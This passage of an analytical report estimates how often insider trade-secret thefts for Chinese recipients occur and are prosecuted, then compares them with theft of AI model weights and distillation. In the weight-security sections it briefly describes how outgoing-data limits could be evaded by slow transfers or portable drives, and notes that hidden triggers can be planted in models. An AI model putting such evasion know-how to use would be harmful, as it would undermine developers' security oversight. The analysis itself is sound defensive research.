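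They also estimated how far back a company should check a departing employee's logs. Of the 93 thefts of intellectual property in the database, 26 had exact dates and met their criteria. For each, they counted the days between the last known theft and the employee's departure, then fitted a geometric distribution to the results. In this model, counting back from departure, each day accounts for the same fraction *p* of the last thefts not yet reached. Their best estimate of *p* was 0.02049, or about 2 per cent. The share of last thefts that a review of the final *d* days would cover is then:

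1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*

This gives 1 − 0.97951^60, or about 71 per cent, for 60 days. Moore and colleagues got almost exactly 70 per cent from 1,000 simulated data sets. Three weeks would cover about a third, and going back more than about 130 days would add little.

The 70 per cent figure is less reliable than it sounds because it comes from the model rather than a count of real cases, and the model fitted those cases poorly. If the true pattern were geometric, a mismatch that large would occur less than 2 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledged the poor fit and called the results preliminary.

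A bigger problem is that the figure covers only each person's last theft. Ding's upload of 2 December 2023 came 34 days before he was due to leave Google, so a 60-day review would have covered it. But it would have missed all the uploads he was convicted for, which had ended more than eight months before his planned last day.

The sample also included only people who had left before their employer discovered the theft, which would have excluded Ding, Chen and Xiaoqing Zheng. The study is therefore good evidence that people who steal and leave often copy late in their employment, but it doesn't show how many people steal and stay.

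A second CERT study (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013, in *Spotlight On*) examined 29 insider thefts from US organisations for beneficiaries in other countries, not only China. Most of the insiders took the material shortly before resigning or starting another job. The researchers knew what access 21 of the insiders had. Of these, 17 had authorised accounts, though six of the 17 lacked permission to see what they took. None of the insiders whose methods are known used malicious code or exploited a technical flaw. On these points, the Apple and Google cases look typical of recorded insider thefts.

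One exception on timing was a product engineer at a car manufacturer who downloaded design specifications nearly two years before leaving and used them to look for work with competitors. He then took thousands more documents the night before his last day.

The victims in the study also discovered thefts in ways that had little to do with monitoring. One found out while interviewing a job applicant who had worked for the recipient. In another case, a foreign competitor's technology advanced suspiciously fast, and an employee of the victim reported a suspected insider. No owner in the table is known to have been alerted by a rival's product, but this second case shows that it can happen.

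In six of the study's 29 cases, foreign organisations made the first approach and provided money or technical means. In 11, the insider approached the foreign organisation and apparently got no help with the theft. In the other 12, it was unclear who had approached whom. The foreign organisations included ordinary companies, so the six thefts may not all have been directed by governments.

Both studies used the same database, which depends on cases becoming public. They cover more cases than the handful of famous prosecutions, but they have the same main weakness, which is that they miss thefts that never became public.

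### What the recipients gained

Stolen know-how seems to have helped two companies, UMC and, if South Korean prosecutors are right, CXMT. Both had machines to test the material on and staff who understood it.

CXMT began in the same year as Fujian Jinhua and went on to mass production. The American export restriction cut Jinhua off from equipment suppliers, but Jinhua also lost UMC, the partner developing its process, while CXMT employed its own engineers. Comparing the two companies therefore cannot show how much of what held Jinhua back was the loss of equipment and how much was the loss of engineering expertise.

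A lack of experienced people seems the more likely reason for Pangang's failure, since it had detailed designs but little help from anyone who had run such a plant. The criminal charges and weak pigment prices are also possible explanations.

Aircraft engines must also be certified as safe before an airline can fly with them, whereas a memory chip maker can sell an imperfect product cheaply while it improves the process.

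The thieves made money more reliably than the recipients gained technology. Liew's contracts were worth about $28 million, though no factory is known to have produced pigment from his designs. According to ITIF, You and her Chinese corporate partner received millions of dollars in Chinese grants. Ding obtained seed investment from MiraclePlus, whose standard terms were $300,000 for 7 per cent of a company. Prosecutors alleged that the product demonstration he sent with his application showed technology Google had built.

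Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the documents to anybody, or even opened them after uploading them to his personal account, The Wire China reported. Steve Novak, a defence expert, thought it "very implausible" that someone could replicate Google's system from the 105 documents at issue. Because Ding was arrested, nobody has tested that opinion by trying to replicate the system. Ding's lawyers later argued that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

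The owner's loss is a poor measure of the recipient's gain. According to Collins and colleagues, thefts for foreign organisations cost victims four times as much on average as thefts for domestic ones. One victim lost a formula that had cost more than half a billion dollars to develop, but a recipient that cannot make the product gains very little from such a formula.

Prosecuted cases probably understate what recipients gain, because an arrest often comes before anyone can use the material, and a theft that did help the recipient would be less likely to reach a court. Agents stopped Zhang and Chen before they could start work in China, and the FBI controlled what David Zheng sent to Xu.

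Court records also document the copying of files better than they document conversations. In August 2022 Yuan Ye, the head of the Chinese start-up Rongshu, asked Ding to tell its software team about Google's internal document library. Ding said it would be better to talk about it when he got back. He added that the documents were confidential but that a person's knowledge was not, once they had left the job. It is not publicly known whether he ever gave the talk. If he did, it could have helped Rongshu without adding any files to the evidence.

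## How often such thefts are prosecuted and how many occur

American prosecutors have brought roughly three or four cases a year under the Economic Espionage Act over thefts for recipients in China. Nobody knows how many such thefts occur. Any estimate depends mainly on assumptions about how many go unnoticed, unreported or uncharged, and plausible assumptions give totals from dozens to hundreds a year.

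### Counting prosecutions

*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim 2021), by the lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim and the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, gives the fullest count. It draws on court filings for every available case under the Act from 1996 to 2020, a total of 190 cases against 276 defendants. Prosecutors accused 46 per cent of the defendants of stealing for people or organisations in China, 42 per cent of stealing for American ones, and only two people of stealing for Russia. Thirty-one defendants faced a charge of economic espionage, and the rest faced only charges of trade secret theft.

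Until 2008, 16 per cent of defendants were of Chinese descent, but from 2009 the majority were. Prosecutors charged an average of 9.7 people a year up to 2009, 13.1 under President Obama and 16.3 in President Trump's first three years. The yearly rate rose under Trump, although Guo (2021) wrote in *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report* that cases had fallen from 105 under Obama to 52 under Trump. Those figures count defendants, not cases, and they cover eight years under Obama but only three and a half under Trump.

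The Justice Department has given higher figures for China's share. It says, in a statement repeated by the House Committee on Homeland Security, that about 80 per cent of economic espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 per cent of trade secret cases have some link to China. These figures and Kim's mostly measure different things, though Guo thought Kim's results contradicted the department. The 80 per cent covers only economic espionage, whereas Kim's 46 per cent covers both offences. Of the 31 defendants in Kim's data who faced an economic espionage charge, 81 per cent were of Chinese descent. That makes the department's figure believable, although descent does not show whom a person stole for.

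The 60 per cent figure is harder to check, because a case can be linked to China without having a Chinese beneficiary. The department may also have counted only recent years. The Washington Times (2020) quoted a department official who put the share at more than two-thirds since 2011.

Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a separate count from court records, press releases and news reports in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021). He found 109 people who committed commercial espionage for China on American soil from 1990 to 2019, leaving out arms-export cases. That is 3.6 people a year, compared with about five defendants a year in Kim's data. A lower figure is expected, because Nowrasteh left out companies, people who spied from abroad and defendants whom the courts had cleared. But his category is broader in one respect, since it includes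 some related crimes such as smuggling.

### Reported incidents and FBI investigations

Hackers often face charges under other laws, so counts based on the Economic Espionage Act miss many of them. CSIS, a Washington think tank, keeps a broader list of 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Among the incidents where CSIS could identify who was responsible and what they wanted, 54 per cent were attempts to get commercial technology, and the rest include thefts of military secrets and spying on politicians. Across all of these incidents, 46 per cent involved hacking.

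The incidents on this list range in size from the case of a single Apple engineer to a hacking campaign against more than 30,000 organisations. Two entries, for June 2012 and February 2013, describe the same intrusions into 23 gas pipeline companies. CSIS also presents some accusations as fact, such as that Jizhong Chen stole Apple's secrets, although no court has convicted him. It acknowledges that the list is probably incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like". It adds that the increase in incidents after 2009 could reflect more spying or just more reporting.

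In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese government attempts to steal American information and technology. He also said that it opened a new counterintelligence case every 12 hours. That is about 730 a year, roughly 200 times the rate of China-related prosecutions in Kim's data. If the number of open investigations was steady, each lasted about 2.7 years on average.

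The gap between the FBI's 730 investigations and the three or four prosecutions does not measure how many thieves escape punishment. An investigation starts with a suspicion, which may be wrong, and the figure of 730 also covers political and military spying. Even when agents find a spy, they may prefer to keep watching or to warn the target.

The FBI had only 44 criminal investigations of trade secret theft open at the end of September 2023, for all countries combined, according to the Department of Justice's *PRO IP Act Annual Report FY 2023*. This appears to contradict the first FBI figure, probably because of how the FBI divides its cases. Criminal investigators hand a case to a counterintelligence squad once they suspect that a state is behind it, according to the FBI's *Intellectual Property Theft/Piracy* page.

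The Department of Justice's *Congressional Report* gives the number of criminal investigations as 102 in September 2014 and 91 a year later. The number has since fallen to less than half the 2014 figure. Thefts may have become rarer, or agents may have referred more cases to counterintelligence. ITIF argued in November 2025 that changing priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had weakened the government's ability to detect Chinese theft. If so, investigations could fall while thefts rose.

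### Prosecutions since 2020

There appears to be no complete count of China-related cases from 2021 to 2026, but the available figures suggest that prosecutions remain rare. The Department of Justice reported that prosecutors brought five cases with a charge of trade secret theft in fiscal year 2023 and none with a charge of economic espionage. Those figures cover all countries and may omit cases that charged only conspiracy. TRAC, a Syracuse University research group that compiles federal records, had counted six prosecutions and three convictions for trade secret theft in fiscal year 2026 by about August.

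Kim's data average 7.6 cases a year, so the recent numbers are similar or slightly lower. If China still accounts for 46 to 60 per cent of cases, two or three of the five cases in 2023 would have had a Chinese recipient.

Some relevant cases would not appear in any of these figures. In September 2024 prosecutors charged Jia Wei, a member of the Chinese army, with breaking into an American communications company's network to steal proprietary information for Chinese organisations. According to the House committee, the alleged break-in came shortly after the company sued a Chinese competitor for stealing trade secrets. The charges were hacking, wire fraud and identity theft, so a search for cases under the Economic Espionage Act would not find his case.

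The number of prosecutions also depends on how readily a country uses its criminal law. Chinese authorities handled more than 1,200 cases of business secret infringement from 2021 to 2024, according to The Record's *Chinese prosecutors raise alarm about growth of domestic IP theft*. That is about 300 a year, dozens of times the American figure, but theft is not necessarily that much more common in China.

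Changes in the law could also affect the American numbers. *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions* (Ritti, 2026) reported that Congress was considering changing wording in the Act that had frustrated prosecutors. If convictions became easier, prosecutors might bring more espionage charges even if the number of thefts stayed the same.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage, and ended it in February 2022. Many of its cases concerned other offences. Nowrasteh identified 30 people in the United States whom the department had prosecuted under the initiative by the end of 2019. Only 12 of them were charged mainly with economic espionage or conspiracy to steal trade secrets. Another six were charged with smuggling, and four with acting as agents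 of a foreign government. The department also took credit for some cases that had begun years before the initiative.

From 2019 prosecutors increasingly pursued academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese funding or jobs. The cases were varied, as a list from the University of Southern California shows. Over three days in April 2021, a judge sentenced a hospital researcher for conspiring to steal trade secrets, a grand jury indicted a mathematics professor for grant fraud, and a jury convicted the former Coca-Cola engineer Xiaorong You of economic espionage. The Justice Department's updated public summary that November highlighted 21 prosecutions, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice Year-End Update Shows “China Initiative” Prosecutions Are Alive* (2021).

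Universities were an unpromising place to look for trade secrets because academics publish most of what they discover. Kim found that only 3 per cent of cases under the Act concerned thefts from research institutions.

The initiative's first trial of an academic ended in an acquittal. Prosecutors had accused Anming Hu, a nanotechnology expert at the University of Tennessee, of hiding his work in China from NASA, which funded some of his research. During the trial, the FBI admitted that it had put Hu under surveillance for two years after he refused to spy for the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. Jurors could not agree on a verdict, and the judge acquitted Hu in September 2021 after finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive NASA. In a single day that July, the department had dropped its cases against five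 other researchers accused of lying about links to the Chinese military.

Serious mistakes also happened before the initiative. In May 2015 FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, the head of Temple University's physics department. Prosecutors accused him of emailing the design of a secret device, the pocket heater, to China. The design he sent was for a different device and was already public, and prosecutors dropped the case months later. Kim described the arrest in *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), an earlier study of cases under the Act. Xi was charged with wire fraud, so neither of Kim's datasets would include him.

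### Are people of Chinese descent more likely to face false charges?

In Kim's 2021 study, 25 per cent of defendants with Chinese names and 11 per cent of those with Western names were never convicted of stealing secrets or any other serious crime. These figures include defendants who were acquitted, had their charges dropped or were convicted only of minor offences such as lying to investigators. Kim described them only as "possibly innocent".

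Federal court records usually do not give a defendant's race, so Kim's team inferred it from names and searched online when a name was ambiguous. They also assumed that defendants were American citizens unless an indictment or press release identified them as foreign, so they may have counted some foreigners as Americans.

The study included only 104 defendants with Chinese names and 137 with Western names, and some of their cases were unfinished. If about 85 and 135 cases had ended, the percentages represent roughly 21 people with Chinese names and 15 with Western names. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The observed gap is 14 percentage points, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 24 points.

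Kim also left out 17 people who were abroad when prosecutors publicly charged them, 16 of them of Chinese descent. Even if all 16 were guilty, including them would lower the figure for Chinese names only from 25 to about 21 per cent, so their exclusion cannot explain the gap.

The government denies that it selects suspects by race. After members of Congress asked about Xi's case and a similar one in 2015, the Justice Department replied that the prosecutors and the FBI had given assurances that race and national origin played no role. The government also argues more generally that unequal effects do not prove an intention to discriminate, according to a summary by Margaret Lewis, a law professor at Seton Hall University. Lewis agreed but still called the initiative "fatally flawed", according to Guo.

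Defenders of the department also argue that Chinese agencies and companies prefer to recruit people of Chinese descent, who are therefore more likely to spy. Yanjun Xu, the intelligence officer who pursued aviation engineers, generally chose people with connections to China. But CSIS, which takes a severe view of Chinese espionage, concluded that nationality, not ethnicity, helps predict spying. Nowrasteh found only five American-born spies of Chinese descent in 30 years. They made up 0.9 per cent of American-born spies, slightly less than Chinese Americans' share of the population.

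The recruitment argument can explain why prosecutors charge more people of Chinese descent, but not why more of those charges fail. If the evidence were equally strong in every case, conviction rates should be about the same across groups. Kim's 2018 study suggested two reasons why the evidence might be weaker against people of Chinese descent. Prosecutors may read ambiguous evidence as proof when a suspect fits their idea of a spy, or they may charge early because they fear the suspect will flee to China.

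Kim's later study found that only one of 249 defendants released on bail fled, which casts doubt on the fear that such defendants will flee. But that figure excludes suspects who leave before they are charged, as the Apple engineer Weibao Wang did on the night of the FBI's search. The risk of flight is therefore a better reason to charge suspects quickly than to deny them bail later.

If agents look harder for thefts that benefit China, they will find a larger share of those thefts than of others, and China's share of prosecutions will exceed its share of thefts. Publicity can make China's share look larger still. Kim found that the Justice Department issued press releases about 83 per cent of defendants with Chinese names but only 51 per cent of those with Western names. If those rates applied to thefts for Chinese and American recipients, the near-even split in the court records would become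 almost two to one in the press releases.

### Estimating the thefts that never reach court

If China's share of cases is the same as its 46 per cent share of defendants, about 87 of Kim's 190 cases were related to China, or 3.5 a year over 25 years. The true number may be somewhat lower. Only 34 per cent of the 136 sampled cases in Kim's 2018 study were for Chinese recipients. That share would give 65 cases, or 2.6 a year, but the sample ends in 2015 and so misses later years, when China-related cases were more common.

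For most thefts to reach court, somebody must notice the theft, the authorities must hear about it, and prosecutors must bring charges. Dividing the number of cases by the combined chance of all this gives an estimate of the total:

thefts a year = cases a year ÷ (chance of notice × chance of report × chance of charges)

The percentages for each step in this table are assumptions, not measurements.

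| | Most thefts caught early in the chain | Most thefts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the theft | 50% | 20% |
| The authorities hear about a noticed theft | 25% | 10% |
| Prosecutors charge somebody over a reported theft | 40% | 25% |
| Combined chance | 5% | 0.5% |
| Estimated thefts a year | 3.5 ÷ 0.05 = 70 | 3.5 ÷ 0.005 = 700 |

Only the chance of charges can be checked against data. If a criminal investigation of trade secret theft takes two years, the FBI's 44 open investigations in 2023 would mean about 22 new ones a year. Prosecutors brought five cases that year, or a little under one for every four new investigations. The FBI presumably does not investigate every report, so the chance that a report leads to charges is probably lower.

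Estimates of how often companies report the thefts they notice are largely guesswork. A company that reports a theft risks bad publicity and may have to discuss its secrets in court. Most of the companies that hackers attacked alongside Google in 2009 said nothing publicly. How often companies notice thefts is even harder to estimate, because nobody can count the thefts that go unnoticed.

CSIS mentions more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits by American companies against Chinese ones, which is about 50 a year if they date from the same period as its list. Some of those claims are surely wrong, and many may concern patents or trademarks instead of secrets. Still, if companies sue that often, the estimate of 70 thefts a year may be too low.

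The 700 in the table is close to the FBI's 730 new investigations a year only by coincidence. The FBI was counting suspicions about many kinds of spying, while the 700 was calculated from three assumed percentages.

The false accusations against Xi and Hu were disastrous for them, but such cases affect the estimated number of thefts less than undetected thefts do. If a quarter of the 87 cases involved no theft, the estimates would fall from 70 to about 53 and from 700 to about 525, whereas uncertainty about detection changes the estimate by a factor of ten.

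### From a number of thefts to a rate

Seventy thefts a year could be many or few, depending on how many companies were at risk. Nowrasteh's figures on spies show how much a rate can differ from a count. He found 583 identified spies who were born in the United States and 184 who were born in China, counting every kind of espionage and arms-export offence. He then used each group's population, added up over 30 years, to calculate the yearly chance that a person in it was an identified spy. That chance was about 1 in 13.1 million for a person born in the United States and 1 in 403,589 for a person born in China.

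The rate was therefore about 32 times as high for people born in China, but still so low that birthplace alone is almost no evidence that a particular person is a spy. About a third of the people who spied for China were not ethnically Chinese, so a company that watched only its Chinese employees would miss many thieves.

Nowrasteh's denominator for people born abroad adds the temporary visitors who arrived each year to the number of residents, so a tourist on a two-week trip counts as much as an engineer who works in California all year. Counting only people with access to valuable secrets would produce a much higher rate for both groups. It might also narrow the gap between them, if a larger share of Chinese-born residents work in engineering and science.

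Calculating a rate for companies requires a similar decision, because there is no agreed list of American companies with secrets that a Chinese competitor would want. The results below use two invented totals for the number of such companies.

| Companies at risk (invented) | 70 thefts a year | 700 thefts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7% per company | 7% per company |
| 1,000 | 7% per company | 70% per company |

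The highest rate is 100 times the lowest, although all four use the same 87 prosecutions.

The House committee cites a 2021 report in which 20 per cent of American companies claimed that Chinese entities had stolen their intellectual property. This figure cannot be turned into a yearly rate of trade secret theft, because the committee does not give the period it covers or the number of companies that answered the survey, and intellectual property also includes trademarks and copyrights.

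### What the lack of a confirmed weight theft can show

By December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights from a leading American developer. Linwei Ding took documents about Google's computers, not a model. The denominator for a rate of weight theft is small and fairly clear, since five developers over the four years from 2023 to 2026 make 20 company-years.

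Statisticians use the "rule of three" for such cases. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. The rule comes from asking how high the rate *p* could be and still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing nothing:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the solution is close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 20 company-years, this approximation gives a limit of 3 ÷ 20, or 15 per cent a year. Solving the equation exactly gives 14 per cent.

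This is only an upper limit on the true rate. If the true rate were 1 per cent a year, there would be an 82 per cent chance of no thefts in 20 company-years. At 10 per cent a year, the chance would still be 12 per cent. So the record so far is compatible with anything from a very low risk to a fairly high one.

The limit also applies only to thefts that become public. If one theft in five becomes public, the limit for all thefts is five times as high, or 75 per 100 company-years. At that rate, each developer would have about a 53 per cent chance of suffering at least one theft in a year, rather than 75 per cent, because some could suffer more than one.

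Late discovery weakens the limit further. Boeing took about three years to notice the theft of its C-17 files. If thefts of weights usually take two years to become known, the lack of news is weak evidence about 2025 and 2026, which leaves only ten company-years. The limit on thefts that become public then doubles to 30 per cent a year. If only one theft in five ever becomes public, the limit on all thefts is 1.5 per company per year, which rules out very little.

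The result also depends on what counts as a theft. In 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers outside the company. Leaving this leak out is reasonable because the weights did not come from a break-in at Meta. If Meta is one of the five developers and the leak is counted, the limit for 20 company-years rises from 15 to about 24 per cent.

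## How stealing model weights would differ

Model weights differ from the drawings and manuals taken in the prosecuted thefts in their size, who can access them, and what a recipient can do with them. Some of these differences make theft more likely than the past cases suggest, and others make it less likely. Chinese developers can also get part of what they want from American models without taking the weights.

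### The size of the file

The size of a model's weights depends on its number of parameters, the numbers it learned in training. American developers seldom disclose how many their best models have, but some Chinese models with published weights have a trillion or more. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a comparison of models on cyber-defence tasks, includes one called Qwen3.8-2.4T, whose name suggests it has 2.4 trillion parameters.

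At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1 terabyte. Moving it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours. The same connection would take about 32 minutes to move the 24 gigabytes that reporters said Xiaolang Zhang took from Apple.

| Connection speed | 24 GB (Apple files) | 1 TB (trillion-parameter model) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 2.2 days | 93 days |
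| 100 megabits a second | 32 minutes | 22 hours |
| 10,000 megabits a second | 19 seconds | 13 minutes |

The large size of model weights can help defenders. Customers need only a model's answers, which are short, so a company can set a low limit on the data leaving the computers that hold the weights without disturbing anyone. Security staff can then detect a theft by adding up how much data has left a machine, without examining its contents, whereas Google's software had to recognise Linwei Ding's documents among six million uploads and downloads a day. With a limit of 1 megabit a second, copying the weights would take about three months, and staff would have that long to notice.

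A model's size protects it much less if the thief can avoid the limit on data transfers. An administrator may have the authority to raise the limit, and a terabyte fits on a portable drive. Developers also copy their own models between data centres, so some very large transfers are routine. A thief could also send the data slowly. Moving a terabyte in six months takes only about half a megabit a second, and Boeing took three years to discover the hackers in its network.

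Criminals already steal this much data. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, described extortionists who took more than a terabyte from a technology provider. In another breach, they went from first access to bulk theft in hours. The size of model weights therefore makes theft less likely only if a company limits outgoing data and notices attempts to get around the limit.

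### Who can reach the weights

No leading developer appears to have published how many employees can copy its weights. Mahmood argued that AI companies cannot operate without giving staff access to weights and trade secrets, and quoted Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "thousands of people" had access to the most important secrets. The number who can copy weights is probably far lower, because an engineer can test a model without being able to copy the file.

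The employees who stole from Apple and Google mostly took material they were allowed to read, and Apple let about 2,700 people open at least one of its confidential car databases. If fewer people can copy a model's weights, an ordinary employee is less likely to steal them.

Two developers strengthened their protections in 2025. Anthropic announced more than 100 security measures when it released Claude Opus 4 in May, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. It said the measures were meant to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun keeping some of its technology on offline computers, using fingerprint scans to control access to rooms, and blocking outside connections unless staff approved them. Outsiders cannot easily check how well such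 measures work.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the think tank RAND, proposes five security levels. Each level describes the attackers that a company at that level should probably be able to stop.

| RAND security level | Attackers the company can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
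| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Most of the employees in the earlier cases would be level 3 attackers. The Chinese army's hackers would be level 4, or level 5 if Beijing made stealing a particular model a top priority. In 2025, Anthropic said it was aiming for security close to level 3, but excluding protection against sophisticated insiders. RAND's researchers thought that reaching level 5 security would take years of more work and government help.

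That help has been limited. Lohn said California's and New York's AI laws contained only "abstract cyber defenses" and suggested that a federal agency order developers to adopt specific ones. According to Mahmood, Congress told the Pentagon to write security standards for AI, but set no deadline for implementing them and applied them only to direct military contractors. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

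Hacking is also becoming easier. In April 2026, Lohn described a Chinese attacker who had linked about twenty AI models to try ordinary hacking techniques against many targets, but he considered the wider danger "more hypothetical than realized". By September, Anthropic had reported that AI carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in its case studies. The company chose those cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such operations are. AI also helps defenders find and fix weaknesses, and Lohn thought it unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

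Mahmood cited interviews by the firm Gladstone AI in which employees of American developers said they believed that foreign states were regularly stealing frontier weights. Researchers at one company joked that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably watching everything it did. These employees know their companies' weaknesses, but they may be assuming that theft has happened because it would be easy, and none of them appears to have produced evidence of a particular theft.

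Mahmood also argued that Beijing could put pressure on employees. He cited an estimate that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American companies had taken their first degree in China, and a Chinese law that requires citizens to assist intelligence work. The law gives officials leverage, but it does not show how often they use it on engineers abroad. As an example, Mahmood said Ding had collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, but the trial judge saw no sign of government ties among Ding's colleagues.

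### What a recipient could do with them

Pangang had detailed designs for a pigment plant but seems to have lacked people who could make one work. Weights are closer to a finished product. A recipient would need software that matched the model's structure, but engineers who run other large models would know how to write it. Weights are therefore more tempting to steal than most of the material in the earlier cases.

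Running a single copy would take few chips. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them, a common number, could hold a terabyte of weights, though long conversations might require a second server. In January 2026 the US government began considering H200 sales to Chinese buyers case by case, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Lohn said in April that China had not yet bought any of the chips covered by the looser rules, but that Chinese companies had smuggled in other American chips worth billions of dollars.

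China's shortage of computing power discourages stealing models for commercial use more than stealing them for spying. Just Security cited an estimate that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 per cent. A company would need many chips to serve a stolen model to millions of customers, and the model's developer might recognise it. An intelligence service looking for flaws in foreign software would need far fewer chips and could keep the model secret.

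Weights also lose value quickly, whereas DuPont's pigment process was still worth stealing sixty years after its first plant opened. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind American ones. If that gap holds, a model stolen on the day of its release would be better than the best Chinese model for only about six months. To stay ahead, the thief would have to steal again or remain inside the developer's network. A model stolen months before its release would be useful for longer.

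Chinese officials might also distrust a stolen model. Lohn said they were well aware that a developer can build its own views or hidden triggers into a model, and that researchers had planted such triggers with only 250 documents. This risk is a good reason not to run a government department on an American model, but it matters less to a hacker who can check whether a software flaw the model finds is real.

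### Training methods

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building and training models, resemble the material in past cases much more closely than model weights do. A training method may be much shorter than the hundreds of manufacturing steps that a Samsung researcher allegedly copied out by hand, so a limit on outgoing data would not stop someone from taking it.

Methods can also keep their value longer than weights, because a recipient that learned a better training method could use it on several generations of its own models. It would still need chips and skilled researchers, but Chinese developers already employ such researchers. A recipient with only the weights could see how the model is structured, but not how its developer chose the training data or which experiments failed.

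A company in China can also get some of this knowledge by hiring people who have it. Aschenbrenner warned that a Chinese developer could offer $100 million to someone with "all the secrets in their head". Hiring that person would be legal, and prosecuting them for anything they revealed from memory would be hard.

More of this knowledge is now in writing. Lohn pointed out that companies that hand work to AI agents first have to put their employees' experience into a form software can read. A hacker could then copy knowledge that previously existed only in engineers' heads. Developers can also leak code by accident, as Anthropic did with the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

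For these reasons, training methods are probably more likely to be stolen than weights, and their theft is easier to miss. Past prosecutions are also a better guide to the theft of methods than to the theft of weights.

### China's motives and the alternatives to theft

Lohn told the commission on 30 April 2026 that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited "until recently". He thought China cared more about reaching many users with free models than about having the most capable ones. Even large American companies use Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers.

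He thought the motive was growing, partly because American developers had lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws and models that were good at finding more. Such a list would be an obvious target for a state hacker. It is much smaller than a set of weights, so its owner cannot protect it by limiting bulk transfers.

For many other purposes, a thief could download a free model instead. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported in June 2026 that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had matched models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks autonomously. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, the best open and closed models differed by at most 0.04 on each measure, scored from 0 to 1, though the typical closed model still did better than the typical open one on most measures.

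How much a thief would gain depends on the remaining gap between American and Chinese models, and estimates of that gap differ. Axios cited Stanford's AI Index, which suggested that Chinese models had largely caught up, while David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Neither estimate provides much information about unreleased models.

China also recruits AI researchers. Lohn said it had used both money, through schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program, and coercion to bring them to China, and that American policies had driven some foreign researchers away. China does not need to steal the methods that willing recruits bring with them.

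### Distillation

The most important alternative to stealing weights is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Answers that show the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful because the developer's model can learn the steps as well as the result. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies distilling a competitor's model without permission.

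In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. In a September report, the company attributed such campaigns to seven developers.

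| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
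| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure; allegedly bought other users' exchanges |

The figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the developers. They may also overstate the amount of training data, because Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Anthropic found that Moonshot had saved at least some of those exchanges, but did not say whether Moonshot had saved them all.

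The totals also depend on what Anthropic detected. In June it told senators that Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic's figure for May to July was five times as high. Some of the difference must be later traffic, but Anthropic may also have found activity it had missed.

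Limits on bulk transfers do not stop distillation. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 8 kilobytes of text, about 1,300 words, they would total 1.2 terabytes, more than the weights of a trillion-parameter model. All of it would have left through Anthropic's service for paying customers.

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, when its science office told federal agencies in a memo that China and other foreign entities were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (Defense One, 2026). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA went further, saying that distillation formed the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy. But they also said that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. That is a weaker claim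 than Mahmood's description of a "coordinated campaign".

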